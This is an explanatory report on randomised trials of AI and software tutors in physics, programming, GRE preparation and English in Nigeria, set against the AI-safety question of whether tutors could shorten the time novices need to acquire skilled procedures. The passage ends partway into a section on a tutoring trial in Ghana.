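# AI tutoring trials and how quickly coached novices acquire procedural skill

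## What is procedural skill, and why might a coach shorten the time it takes to learn?

An AI tutor is software that sets or follows a learner's task, responds to each attempt and adapts its help. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* dates the technology to the late 1960s. Older tutors use hand-written rules, while recent ones use language models, the systems behind chatbots, and can discuss almost any subject. Researchers have tested AI tutors in randomised trials on physics, programming, schoolwork and simulated surgery, and military trainers tried computer coaching for technicians decades ago. This work is also relevant to people who study the risks of AI. Some dangerous technical skills have stayed rare partly because they take years to learn, and a tutor available to anyone might shorten that time.

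### Knowing and doing

Suppose one computer in an office cannot open any website, while the machines around it can. A trainee may know every relevant fact: each machine needs a numerical address, traffic leaves the office through a router, and a lookup service turns a website's name into one of those addresses. That trainee could pass a written exam but, when faced with the faulty machine, may still restart everything, change three settings at once and introduce a second fault.

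Procedural skill is the ability to carry out a task correctly, as opposed to being able to state facts about it. For example, a practised technician diagnosing a network fault tries to reach an outside machine by its IP address. If the address works and the machine's name does not, the cable and the router are probably fine and the DNS lookup service is the suspect, so one test has removed most of the possible causes.

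*Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, describes much school knowledge as "inert", meaning that pupils have it but cannot use it. In one of its examples, mathematics students rely on the way textbooks usually present a problem, and are often lost when a problem looks different. Trainees face the same difficulty with real network faults, which don't look like textbook problems and arrive as a colleague's complaint that the internet is down.

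### Tacit knowledge and apprenticeship

The technician can easily write down a rule like "Try the number before the name", but not how long to wait before deciding that a test has failed, which blinking light matters, or when to ignore the colleague's theory of the fault. Knowledge that experts use but only partly put into words is called tacit knowledge, an idea that the physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced in the 1950s. People usually gain it by practising beside someone skilled.

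*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, by the sociologist Collins (2000), describes physicists' attempts to repeat a measurement of the quality factor of sapphire crystals. The more slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, the higher its quality factor. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported extremely high values, up to 400 million. Groups at several Western universities tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 none got much past 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high reading. During another week-long visit, in June 1999, the Glasgow group passed 100 million.

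The Russians had published much of the method. They mentioned in their book that the thread holding the crystal needed a fatty film, but there are no words for the right amount of grease, and the visitor applied it by running the thread across the nose or behind an ear. The Glasgow physicists thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a result after a morning of identical readings, whereas the visitor would go on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts.

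Collins sorts what passes between people on such visits into five kinds:

- *Concealed knowledge*: tricks that experts keep to themselves, or that journals have no space for.
- *Mismatched salience*: the expert does not realise that something needs saying, and the novice does not know to ask.
- *Ostensive knowledge*: things people can show or point to but not describe.
- *Unrecognised knowledge*: habits that matter, though the expert is unaware of it.
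- *Uncognizable knowledge*: abilities such as forming acceptable sentences in one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how.

The differences matter for any claim about coaching. In a case of mismatched salience, a technician could easily say "wait for the light to settle" but never thinks to. A coach who sees the trainee pull the cable too early can correct this in one sentence. It is much harder to see how a coach working in words could help with the last kind.

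The sapphire case is limited evidence. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, and mentions an Australian group that reported repeating the result independently in July 1999, so personal contact, though the usual route, may not have been the only one.

Apprenticeship is the old way of arranging that contact. In the AFT's account, the master demonstrates the task, supports the apprentice's attempts and slowly removes the support. The master coaches throughout, from choosing tasks to diagnosing problems. Apprenticeship works, but it is slow for reasons that have little to do with how fast people can learn. The tasks available depend on what work comes in, so an apprentice technician may see a particular fault once a year. The master also has other work and can take on only so many apprentices.

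### The safety argument in outline

The same gap between instructions and performance has helped limit who can do some kinds of dangerous work. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing such weapons. It concludes that if no new generation of designers learned this knowledge, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes a Soviet weapons plant that received extensive protocols and samples from the institute behind the design. The plant's staff could not close the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. The plant took five years to achieve production,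 and its staff spent much of that time adapting the protocol to the new site.

Ordinary laboratory work is similar on a small scale. A protocol may include the instruction to "pipette gently", which means moving a liquid with a fine dropper without damaging what is in it. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that "gently enough" depends on the liquid, the volume and the instrument, and that a novice who gets it wrong spoils the sample without knowing why.

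Some dangerous work has always required skill that written instructions could not provide. People took years to acquire that skill beside experts, who were few and could refuse to teach. The safety concern is that an AI that answers questions during the work might provide part of what those experts did, and to anyone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes this worry and compares the help to technical support talking a non-technical person through a computer problem, but over weeks or months.

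Some evidence suggests that models can now give help of this sort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that non-experts might struggle to follow a laboratory protocol from text alone, and that in mid-2025 models first beat experts on questions that paired a novice's problem with a photograph. Answering such questions well does not necessarily make a novice competent, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a novice could tell good advice from bad.

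### What a coach does that a manual cannot

Manuals and videos have some use. Watching a whole job before trying it gives learners a mental picture that helps them understand later corrections, which is one of the reasons apprenticeship works, according to AFT. But a coach responds to the learner's own attempt, while a video plays the same way whatever the viewer has just done.

A coach has to observe the trainee's work, which is easy when it happens on a screen. If the trainee types commands to test a network, software can record each one, and VanLehn describes tutoring systems as built around such steps. The tutor still has to infer the thinking behind each step. Physical work with a cable or a soldering iron is harder to observe, because the software needs a camera or the learner's own description, and a novice may well leave out an important detail.

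The coach then diagnoses the error. A trainee who resets the router when only one machine is affected may not know the test with the number, may know it but not have thought of it, or may have run it and misread the result. Each calls for a different reply. Rule-based tutors can make this diagnosis only for errors their designers foresaw. In VanLehn's example, an algebra student enters 18.45 where the correct rounding is 18.46. A tutor can suggest checking the rounding if that error is in its library; otherwise it can only mark the line wrong and invite the student to look again. A language model doesn't need such a list, but its diagnosis can be fluent and still wrong.

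Feedback also has to come at a useful time. A trainee who changes three settings on Monday and learns on Tuesday that one was a mistake may not remember the reasons for any of them. Tutoring systems differ in when they give feedback. Andes, a physics tutor, immediately colours each step green or red. Sherlock, which trained people to find faults in aircraft electronics, gave no feedback during the task unless a step would have caused serious damage or injury. Afterwards it showed the trainee's steps next to an expert's. Immediate correction keeps trainees from spending a long time on a wrong approach, while delayed feedback gives them a chance to catch their own errors, as they will have to do on the job.

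The coach's next duty is to choose what the learner practises. Some tutors keep setting tasks from one unit until the learner has mastered it. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, used in American high schools, estimates mastery of each component of the subject separately, so it can pick a problem that combines many familiar components with, say, two new ones. Choosing practice tasks may save the network trainee the most time, because a fault that occurs once a year in the office can occur three times in an afternoon on a simulator.

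Finally, the coach withdraws its help. Steve, a tutor for operating complex machinery, can demonstrate a procedure, then hint before each step, then leave the learner to try alone. Without this withdrawal, the learner may become good only at following hints. VanLehn notes that some learners also exploit the software's feedback by guessing rapidly until it marks a step correct. Coached practice means repeated attempts at realistic tasks, with feedback and hints that the coach withdraws as the learner improves.

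This kind of coaching may not require a human. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn reviewed research on human tutoring and concluded that human tutors and one class of tutoring software behave quite similarly and are about equally effective.

### How a randomised trial measures learning

AFT reports that a coaching method for poor readers raised their comprehension scores from 15 to 85 percent in about twenty sessions. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of this large gain the coaching caused, because pupils also get older, get used to the test and have other lessons.

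A randomised trial deals with this by adding a control group. For example, a computer might randomly assign half of 200 network trainees to practise with an AI tutor and the other half, the control group, to practise without it. Because the assignment is random, the groups should start out roughly alike in experience, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. If trainees chose for themselves, the keenest might all pick the tutor and make it look better than it is. At the end, both groups sit the same test. Any difference too large to be due to chance is the effect of being offered the tutor.

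That effect is always relative to what the control group did instead, so the choice of control can change the result a great deal. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to pupils' mistakes. Some saw example replies but no guidance. Others read a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert teachers. A third group read a guide that a language model had written after processing 320 tutoring exchanges that included the experts' actual replies. The novices' replies were scored from 0 to 10. The model's guide narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.93 points compared with no guidance, and by 0.52 points compared with the interview-based guide.

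So the same guide's advantage looks almost twice as large when it is compared with nothing as when it is compared with the best existing alternative. The experiment also suggests that a model can describe some of what experts do but don't mention, although the advantage over the experts' guide came from warmer replies. Cho and colleagues found no clear difference between the two guides in usefulness to the pupil.

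Safety researchers call the ability a person gains from access to AI "uplift", and they too must measure it against a group without the AI. A control group with no materials would exaggerate uplift, because real novices have manuals, videos and a search engine. Testing whether a tutor could replace an apprenticeship requires a different comparison, with learners who have an expert beside them.

### Effect size

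Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common scale. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose the trainees with the tutor average 64.5 out of 100 on a test of fault-finding, the control group averages 60, and the standard deviation is 15:

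effect size = (64.5 − 60) / 15 = 0.3 SD

Percentiles make this easier to picture. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 62 percent of the control group score below 64.5, so a gain of 0.3 SD would move a learner from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. A gain of 1 SD, from 60 to 75, would move the same learner to about the 84th. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education studies for the US Education Department, also reports this change in percentile rank and calls it the improvement index. For a quick conversion, von Hippel, in *Multiply by 37 (or Divide by 0.023)*, recommends multiplying the gain in SD by 37 to get percentile points. This gives 11 points for 0.3 SD, close to the exact 12, and is a good approximation up to about 0.8 SD.

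An effect of 0.3 SD is a good result by the standards of education. Von Hippel finds that the most effective third of educational interventions raise scores by more than 7 percentile points, and the least effective third by 2 or fewer. Human tutoring averages about 0.29 SD, according to a summary of the tutoring trials by the American Institute for Boys and Men, a research organisation.

The figure is easy to misread, though. It depends partly on who took part. If the trainees had all been of similar ability, with a standard deviation of 5, the same 4.5 marks would have been an effect of 0.9 SD. It also depends on chance. With 50 trainees in each group, a measured effect of 0.3 SD is compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 0.7. With 500 in each, the range is roughly 0.2 to 0.4. An effect size measures a gain in test scores, and converting that into weeks of training saved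 requires knowing how quickly scores rise with practice. Nor does it measure competence, since a trainee who has moved from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of a group of beginners may still be unable to fix the office network.

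## How much did students learn from AI tutors in physics and programming?

In randomised trials, the gains from AI tutors have ranged from zero to about 0.6 SD, with the largest in an undergraduate physics course. In programming, beginners who use AI usually do better on the exercises but often do no better on tests they take without it.

### The Harvard physics trial

Kestin, Miller and colleagues ran the physics trial at Harvard in autumn 2023 and published it in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. The 194 participants were taking Physical Sciences 2, a physics course for life-science majors. In the first week, one group went to class while the other worked through the same topic with an AI tutor in their dorm rooms. The groups swapped the next week. The topics were surface tension and fluid flow, and students took a short test before and after each lesson. Every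 student learns both ways in this design, called a crossover, so it matters less if one group has more students who are strong in physics.

The AI tutor was compared with strong classroom teaching. Kestin teaches by "active learning", in which students attempt problems with their neighbours, get feedback from the instructor, and hear explanations after some struggle. In the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Miller described the course as already "very, very well taught".

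Students averaged 4.4 on the test after a lesson with the tutor and 3.6 after a class. Their gains over the first test were about twice as large with the tutor, which implies a starting score of around 2.8. The difference is 0.63 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 74th. That is a large effect, but the doubling, which news reports led with, makes it sound even larger because a single class had raised scores by less than a point. Students also finished sooner with the tutor. *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, Liang's commentary on the preprint, gives a median of 49 minutes with the tutor and 60 in class, although a class lasts an hour regardless of how fast students learn.

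Kestin's team built their tutor, PS2 Pal, on OpenAI's GPT and wrote separate instructions for each lesson. They supplied the correct solutions in advance so that the model would not make up its own, and added the feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class. They instructed it to give away only one step at a time and to encourage students to try before it revealed an answer. They also limited its replies to a few sentences because ChatGPT tends to ramble. In KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, Kestin argues that these teaching rules explain the tutor's success, because other developers had given their tutors answer keys and failed.

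That may be right, but the trial cannot confirm it, because no group used an ordinary chatbot or did the same activities at home with printed hints and solutions. The students with the tutor worked alone and at their own pace, and either of those might have helped regardless of what the tutor wrote. The researchers credit self-pacing as well as personal feedback.

The evidence also covers only two short lessons. Students took the test straight afterwards, and no later test measured how much they remembered. The questions tested their understanding of the two topics and didn't require them to set up apparatus or take measurements. The sessions had a fixed time and a proctor watching over Zoom, so the trial provides little evidence of how much people would use such a tutor on their own. Kestin was also trying PS2 Pal, which ran on the models of the time, as a homework assistant, and told KQED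 that it looked helpful for basic problems but not for advanced ones.

A larger trial in British schools found about half the effect. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils preparing for GCSE science exams, which they sit at about 16, either used an AI tutoring platform called Medly or revised as usual. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks and the control group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD. But 31 percent of the pupils who took the first test (38 percent in physics) never took the second, and the control group lost more pupils than the Medly group. The true effect is larger than 0.33 SD if the pupils who dropped out of the control group were mostly weak, and smaller if they were mostly strong.

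### The LISP tutor

Researchers were measuring how much software tutors helped programming students long before language models existed. In the early 1980s, John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University built a tutor for beginners in LISP, a programming language then popular in AI research. The group wrote several hundred rules describing how a competent student writes a program, along with rules for common mistakes. The software compared the code with these rules as the student typed, and interrupted as soon as the code no longer matched any path it recognized to a correct solution.

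In *The LISP Tutor* (1985), Anderson and Reiser measured how long students took to complete the same lessons. Students with a human tutor needed 11.4 hours, students with the software needed 15, and students working on their own needed 26.5. All three groups did about equally well on a test afterward. In a second comparison, students with the software finished their exercises about 30 percent faster than students without it and scored 43 percent higher on the final exam. These studies were small, but they measured time directly, whereas many of the language-model trials fix the time and measure only the score.

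Corbett and Anderson later looked at how much the timing of feedback contributed. For *Locus of Feedback Control in Computer-Based Tutoring* (2001), they gave students four versions of a successor to the LISP tutor:

- one pointed out each error at once and made the student fix it before going on
- one marked the error but let the student choose when to fix it
- one commented only when the student asked
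- one gave no help with individual steps.

Programming students who had to fix errors immediately finished soonest, in about a third of the time taken by students who got no help on steps. On later tests, they did about as well as the two other groups that got feedback but did not have to fix errors immediately.

### Language-model tutors for beginners

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest and largest of the recent programming trials. Students at ten high schools in Taipei learned Python for five months in 2025. They all had the same lessons and chatbot, which gave hints and explained error messages but held back the answer until a student had made a real effort. Half the students, chosen at random, got a fixed series of practice problems from easy to hard, while software chose each problem for the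 other half.

Older tutors chose the next problem from a record of right and wrong answers. This works badly for programming, where beginners almost never get a program right first time, often because of a typing slip. The Taipei software instead estimated how well each student started, how fast they were improving and how good they would be after solving every problem. It updated the estimate after each problem, using a language model's count of the student's serious attempts and the model's judgement of whether the student had used the chatbot to understand the problem or to try to get the answer. The software then simulated many possible sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, and set the first problem from the best sequence.

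Students took the final exam on paper, without devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with individually chosen problems scored 0.15 SD higher than the rest. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Every student had the chatbot, so these figures measure the effect of choosing problems well, not the effect of the chatbot.

The two groups completed almost exactly the same number of problems, but the students with chosen problems spent longer on the platform and made more attempts. In the statistical analysis, this extra effort accounts for nearly all of the gain. Chung and colleagues warn that the effort may not have caused the gain, because they did not randomise effort. If it did, that counts against the idea that a tutor shortens training, since these students learned more by working longer.

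Other trials did include a group without AI, and their results are less encouraging. Bassner and colleagues (2026) reported one in *Less stress, better scores, same learning*, which TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* discusses. The trial compared students who had an unrestricted assistant, a tutor that could not write code for them, or no AI. Both kinds of AI raised scores on the task, but neither increased the gain in knowledge, according to Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*.

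Feedback on error messages follows a similar pattern. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, rejects programs that break the language's rules, and beginners often cannot understand its error messages. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reviews two trials in which a language model explained these messages more plainly. In Pankiewicz and Baker's trial of 248 students, the explanations helped students fix their errors faster. In the other, which had 257 beginners and 141 C# exercises, almost all the benefits vanished once the explanations stopped.

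Beginners can learn less when they use an ordinary chatbot. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students did programming tasks with ChatGPT and 26 did them without. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the tasks, against 69 percent for the others, and took about half as long on the third task. But the ChatGPT group scored lower on a quiz immediately afterwards, with 41 percent against 53, and on another two days later, with 39 percent against 52. The gap on the later quiz is 0.77 SD, larger than the Harvard effect and in the opposite direction. Developers learning a new code library also scored lower on a quiz when they used AI, with about 50 percent against 65 without it, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*.

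One likely reason is the kind of help students ask for. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) combines field data with two laboratory experiments. Students who asked a model for explanations learned more, while those who asked for solutions learned less. Copying and pasting made it easier to take solutions, and the Taipei platform had disabled both.

A tutor can limit its help without refusing to help at all. Hou and colleagues had 131 adults do three Python tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor built whatever the learner asked for, and another only asked questions. The third started with a question, gave more help each time the learner didn't use what it had given, and returned to questions as soon as the learner did. This adaptive tutor frustrated people less than the one that only asked questions, and it gave the full answer less often, in one session in sixteen compared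 with one in six. Hou and colleagues did not measure how much anyone learned, so we don't know whether the adaptive tutor was more effective. In *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), students with an AI coach that rationed its hints felt more confident than students with unrestricted AI, but both groups' scores on a test of programming concepts rose by about the same amount.

*AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) reports a trial of the same material at two universities. The AI-generated traces improved immediate test results at Delft, mainly in a lesson on loops, but made no overall difference at Toronto.

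*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found ten studies of AI and learning to program, with 1,069 participants in total. Only four were experiments. Three of the ten let students in the AI group use AI during the final test, which measures assisted performance, or how well a person does with the AI's help. Measuring retained skill, or what a person can still do later, requires a test without AI. Anyone pooling these studies therefore has to check which of the two each one measured.

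### StudentBench

The trials described so far compared AI tutoring with a class, ordinary revision or no AI. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human ones on the GRE, a test that many American graduate schools use for admissions. Its 2,383 participants were adults with a median age of 21. Each took a 27-question test modelled on the GRE's mathematics or verbal section and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor in a text chat, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the GRE. Finally, they took a second test with new questions and no help.

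The human tutors were experts who had either written GRE questions professionally or taught GRE preparation for at least five years. The AI tutors had much less preparation than PS2 Pal. They were general-purpose models with short instructions, and they planned the lesson and wrote the practice problems themselves.

Average scores rose by 14.9 percentage points with human tutors, by 12.1 to 16.0 with individual AI tutors, and by 7.8 in the control group, where people just reviewed their errors and took a similar test again. After adjustment for starting scores, the AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 points more than the control group's gain, or about one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Starting scores had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, so the benefit was about 0.3 SD for one hour.

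Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring were equivalent. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than the researchers decided in advance to ignore. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, because a small trial can easily miss a real one. The limit was a quarter of a standard deviation of the learning gains, or 4.09 points in either direction. The AI tutors came out 0.58 points behind the human tutors, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead, well within the limit.

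The limits were generous, however. Human tutoring beat the control videos by about 7 points, and the AI tutors could have lost more than half of that advantage and still passed. The interval is more reassuring, since it excludes a loss of more than about a third of it.

The data on human tutors are limited to 140 sessions, with nine tutors in each section. Many sessions share tutors or students, so they form only seven separate clusters, one of which contains 102 sessions. In the verbal section alone, the human tutors were 2.19 points ahead and the test did not establish equivalence. A simpler check that grouped sessions by tutor did not establish equivalence in either section. However, the combined result held when the researchers left out each human tutor in turn. It also fits an earlier British trial of mathematics tutoring, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025),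 in which human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM model. Pupils helped by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better on a measure of knowledge transfer than pupils helped by a human alone, with an interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

Stronger models did not clearly teach better. This is a selection of the StudentBench results:

| Tutor | Average gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
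| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 | 11.3 to 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 11.1 to 15.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| No tutoring | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

The differences among the twelve AI tutors that taught both sections could easily be due to chance (p = 0.755). Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.8, but its students gained less. Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, cost under seven cents a session, while GPT-5.5 Pro cost over 21 dollars. But with only about 160 sessions per model, the trial could have missed a real difference of two or three points.

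Expert tutors saw differences between the models' lesson plans, but better plans did not reliably lead to higher scores. Speed may have mattered more. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies were correlated with more messages from the student, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. GPT-5.4 mini typically replied in about two seconds and GPT-5.5 Pro in 31. These correlations do not show that speed caused the gains, and they did not hold in the verbal sessions. The subject may also have hidden the advantage of a stronger model, because GRE mathematics goes no further than high-school algebra, which small models already handle well. A weak model might tutor much worse in a subject where it makes mistakes.

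Like the Harvard trial, StudentBench had no group that worked through practice problems alone, so nobody knows how much the conversation added. Both studies also gave the final test immediately after the lesson. These gaps matter for a skill that someone has to use months later. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) audited studies of language-model tutors and found the least evidence on transfer, the use of a skill on a different task, and on delayed retention. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did test people twice. Access to AI raised test scores by 7.2 percentage points in the first session. By the second session, the advantage had fallen to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

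### Bloom's two standard deviations

Discussions of AI tutoring often cite a much larger effect from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), in which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations, or "two sigma", above pupils in an ordinary class. The average tutored pupil did better than 98 percent of the class. Few school systems could pay for a tutor for every child, so Bloom challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked as well. His result is still used as a benchmark. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* cites it in connection with chatbots that help pharmacy students, but that pilot found no statistically significant difference between active users and non-users.

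Bloom's evidence came mainly from experiments by two doctoral students, which lasted about three weeks. Later reviews covered many more studies and found typical effects far below two standard deviations (SD). In *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011), VanLehn put human tutoring at 0.79 SD above no tutoring, and software that responds to each step of a student's work at 0.76. VanLehn also noted that Bloom's tutored pupils had to meet a higher standard on each unit before moving on than pupils in the mastery-learning class. The stricter standard may therefore explain some of the effect Bloom reported.

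Kulik and Fletcher, in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), pooled 50 evaluations of tutoring software and found a median effect of 0.66 standard deviations (SD). The average effect was 0.73 SD on tests that researchers or teachers had written to fit the lessons, but only 0.13 SD on standardised tests. A more recent review of American schools, *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), found a smaller gap. Its average effect was 0.48 SD on researchers' own tests, with a wide margin of error, and 0.20 SD on standardised ones. The effect was also larger on tests taken straight after the teaching (0.46 SD) than on tests at the end of the school year (0.16 SD).

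The Harvard result looks less like a breakthrough beside these reviews, because its effect of 0.63 SD, on an immediate test of exactly what the lesson covered, is close to the median that Kulik and Fletcher found for the older, mostly rule-based software. Effects are smaller over longer periods, as in Taipei. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found that AI tools instructors designed for their own classes raised exam scores by 0.32 SD over whole terms. That is about the same as the 0.29 SD average for human tutoring programmes.

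The most relevant test depends on why someone is learning. A school wants pupils to get better at mathematics in general, so a standardised test is the fairer measure. For someone who wants to carry out one procedure and may not care about general ability, the larger effects on narrow tests could be more relevant. Of the subjects here, programming is the closest to carrying out a single procedure, and it is where language models most often improved students' work without improving what they could do alone.

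## What do the trials in Nigeria and Ghana show, and what does "two years of schooling in six weeks" mean?

Most learners in the trials covered so far, such as Harvard's physics students, had access to good teaching. In Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone, researchers tried AI tutors with pupils who had much less expert help, and found gains of about 0.24 to 0.36 SD. That is close to the 0.33 SD in the British science trial. The Nigerian result is usually summarised as "two years of schooling in six weeks", which sounds far larger because pupils in poorer countries tend to learn slowly at school.

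### After-school English in Benin City

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) report a trial that the World Bank ran in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. The team invited first-year senior secondary pupils, typically 15 years old, at nine public schools with computer rooms, and about half signed up. The team assigned these volunteers by lottery, 657 to the programme and 671 to a control group that had only ordinary lessons.

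The programme offered twelve after-school sessions of 90 minutes, two a week. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each session covered one topic from the English curriculum. The teacher handed out an opening prompt meant to make the model tutor pupils with questions and local examples instead of just giving answers. The pairs then chatted freely while the teacher walked around and kept them on task. The teachers had three days of training and did not teach the topic themselves. Power cuts and lost connections interrupted some sessions, and many pupils struggled to create accounts in the first weeks.

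Both groups then took a multiple-choice test on paper. Pupils who won the lottery, including those who never came to a session, scored on average 0.31 SD higher than those who lost it. Most questions tested English, but some tested knowledge of AI and basic digital skills. The gain was 0.31 SD on the AI questions, 0.24 on English (0.23 in the paper's abstract) and 0.14 on digital skills.

San Martin and Sajid (2025) reviewed *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank, reran its analysis and reproduced every result. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but the trial itself still has weaknesses. The most serious is that so many pupils missed the test.

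### Missing pupils and missed sessions

Only 64 percent of the lottery winners and 50 percent of the losers took the final test. The main estimates include only 654 of the original 1,328 pupils, because pupils also needed an earlier exam mark to be counted. As in the British science trial, the missing pupils could have biased the result in either direction.

To check how much the uneven losses could matter, De Simone and colleagues removed the surplus of winners from the comparison, first by dropping the highest-scoring winners and then by dropping the lowest. The overall effect ranged from 0.26 to 0.33 SD, and the effect on English from 0.20 to 0.24. This is reassuring, but the method assumes that winning the lottery never made a pupil less likely to take the test, and the results apply only to pupils who would have taken it whether they won or lost.

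Without Idia College, a school that supplied about a third of the sample, the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is only marginally significant. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample. But a smaller sample usually makes an estimate less certain without halving it, so the programme may have worked much better at that school than elsewhere. Nearly four in five of the pupils were girls, and the estimated effect for boys was about zero, with a wide margin of error. The researchers warn that a single low-performing girls' school may account for the difference between the sexes.

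Attendance averaged 72 percent, or about 13 hours per pupil. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a blog post about the results, lists flooding, teacher strikes and after-school jobs among the reasons for absence. Each extra day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.03 SD, and the researchers found no sign that the benefit shrank with more attendance.

The lottery supports part of this claim. Because chance decided who could attend, the researchers can divide the gap between winners and losers by the number of days that winners typically came:

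0.31 SD / about 9.4 days = 0.033 SD per day

This is an average over the whole programme, so it cannot show whether the tenth session helped as much as the third. To find out, the researchers had to compare pupils who came often with pupils who came rarely, but nobody assigned attendance at random. Pupils with better earlier marks and from better-off homes came more often. Adjusting for earlier marks helps, but a pupil who works after school may miss sessions and also have less time for homework, and would then score lower even if the sessions were useless.

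The distinction matters because De Simone and colleagues extrapolate the gain per session to a full school year. At 0.031 SD per session, 72 sessions would produce a gain of 2.2 SD, more than Bloom's two sigma. The trial had only twelve sessions, so this forecast depends on the gain per session staying constant over six times as many.

### The school exam

The pupils also took their schools' regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work. Lottery winners scored 0.21 SD higher. The World Bank's researchers did not write this exam, so the result is some evidence that the pupils had learned more than how to answer the project's own questions. It is less certain than the main result because it drops to 0.13 SD when the researchers give more weight to the kinds of pupil who were more often missing from the data.

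The World Bank team suggest in their blog post that pupils may have used their new skill with AI to study other topics on their own. That is possible, but pupils who read English slightly better would also find every question in an English exam slightly easier.

This exam took place on 12 July 2024, the day after the last session. The trial had no delayed test, so it did not measure retained skill, though people sometimes take the exam as a sign that the gains lasted.

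### Three objections

The headline effect of 0.31 SD includes marks for knowing about AI, which the pupils had just spent six weeks using. Critics can fairly object to counting those marks in a test of "learning". De Simone and colleagues report English separately and treat it as their main outcome. The English effect, 0.24 SD, avoids the objection, so it is the better figure to quote and the headline is best ignored.

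It is harder to rule out that some of the gain came from extra time alone, because lottery winners spent about 13 more hours on English than the control group. De Simone and colleagues reply that human tutoring has little effect unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, so more time in a room with a teacher and 30 pupils could not explain a gain of this size. Three of the team add, in the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, that other tutoring programmes in the region have often had much smaller effects despite smaller groups and more hours. These comparisons involve different pupils in different studies. A third group that spent the same afternoons with a teacher but no chatbot would have provided more convincing evidence, and the researchers propose one for future work.

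The team do not try to separate the teachers' effect from the software's. "We cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone," they write, though they believe it played a central role. They credit the whole package, including the prompts and the work in pairs.

The measured effect is probably smaller than the true one, because a few teachers let control pupils into the sessions, and pupils from both groups met every day at school and could pass on what they had learned.

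### Rori in Ghana

Pupils worked more independently in an earlier trial in Ghana. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports this trial of Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. The school network Rising Academies built Rori and employs one of the paper's authors.

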